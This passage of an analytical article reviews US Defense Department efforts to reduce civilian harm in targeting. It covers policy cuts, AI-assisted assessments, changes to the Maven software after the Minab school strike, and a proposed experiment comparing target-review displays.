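The US military adopted several of these remedies as policy in the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, published in August 2022. One of the plan's 11 objectives was to reduce target misidentification, including errors caused by confirmation bias. Commands were to train staff about cognitive biases and set up red teams, independent groups that look for alternative explanations and can act as devil's advocates. The Joint Staff was to standardise the words for degrees of certainty. Rules on positive identification were to address how sure staff must be of a target's function as well as its location. Officials were also to add information about civilians to the main targeting databases.

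The Department of Defense instruction *DoDI 3000.17* (December 2023) made much of the plan standing policy. It called for better graphical displays of civilians and civilian buildings, and for a school to train red teams.

The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. Hegseth announced no decision, but the department stopped funding the planned database on civilian harm and lost or reassigned many of the staff. By the end of September 2025, it had not fully completed any of the objectives. The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with its own instruction, which federal law requires it to have.

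*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica report carried by Defense One, says the programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen. The Army's acting secretary had called it redundant, but Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification", and no commander Hegseth polled favoured abolishing the programme. Central Command's team fell from 16 people to one. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) also reports that one person remained but puts the team's original size at ten, citing the command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper.

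The Intercept also describes an AI assistant that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre developed as its staff fell from 40 to nine. In an Army exercise, the assistant cut the time needed to assess the civilian surroundings by 97 per cent, but a fast assessment could still be wrong if it was based on an outdated database.

Staff on the programme had sometimes acted as red teams and argued against strikes, so the cuts removed people who could have questioned a label. They still might not have caught the error at Minab. A defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. In April 2026, the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time posts.

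Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the school strike, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has strengthened its reviews of planned targets before a strike.

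Checking public sources addresses a known failure, since online maps clearly labelled the school, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. But Maven cannot correct the military's main databases, so an analyst may resolve a flag and leave the wrong label there for the next user. Flags are also easy to ignore, as Adam's non-experts showed, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike. The new flags would protect better if the software blocked approval until someone recorded how they had resolved the conflict.

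### A trial to compare displays

A good experiment would test the remedies separately, because comparing the original nomination with the rewritten one wouldn't show which change caused the difference. The design below varies three parts of the display.

| Part of the display | Versions |
|---|---|
| Category | "Operative" alone; a description plus the label, its definition and its error rate; a description with no label |
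| Consequences | One-sided, as in the original; gains and losses of both striking and waiting |
| Case against | No request; the reviewer must write one before deciding |

These combine into 12 displays. Researchers would randomly assign 720 working target reviewers, 60 to each display, and have each judge 50 nominations under realistic time limits. The nominations should come from old cases in which later, independent evidence established who the nominated person was. A panel that had seen this evidence, but not the original labels, would classify 40 as sound and 10 as unsound. The researchers should publish their analysis plan in advance, as Sivaraman and colleagues did.

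With those numbers, the experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mistaken approvals from 30 to 25 per cent between any two versions of the category field. This assumes that decisions by the same reviewer are only weakly correlated (0.1). Working reviewers would probably be harder to recruit than the military personnel in *Black Box Warfare*.

The main outcomes would be how many sound and unsound nominations the reviewers approve. Researchers could use these counts to calculate discrimination and the criterion. They should also record how long each decision takes, how often reviewers ask for more information, and whether reviewers notice civilians the software has not marked. Asking each reviewer to estimate the probability that the man is a member would show whether a display makes people better informed or only more hesitant.

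Even clear results might not identify one best display. Suppose reviewers using the first display approve 34 of the 40 sound nominations and 4 of the 10 unsound ones, while those using the second approve 30 sound and 2 unsound. The second display prevents two mistaken strikes but leaves four more real members free. If killing the wrong person is twice as bad as leaving a member free, the displays are equally good. If it is three times as bad, the second is better. Commanders and their governments would have to set that ratio before the trial, because setting it afterwards would let them pick the display they already preferred.
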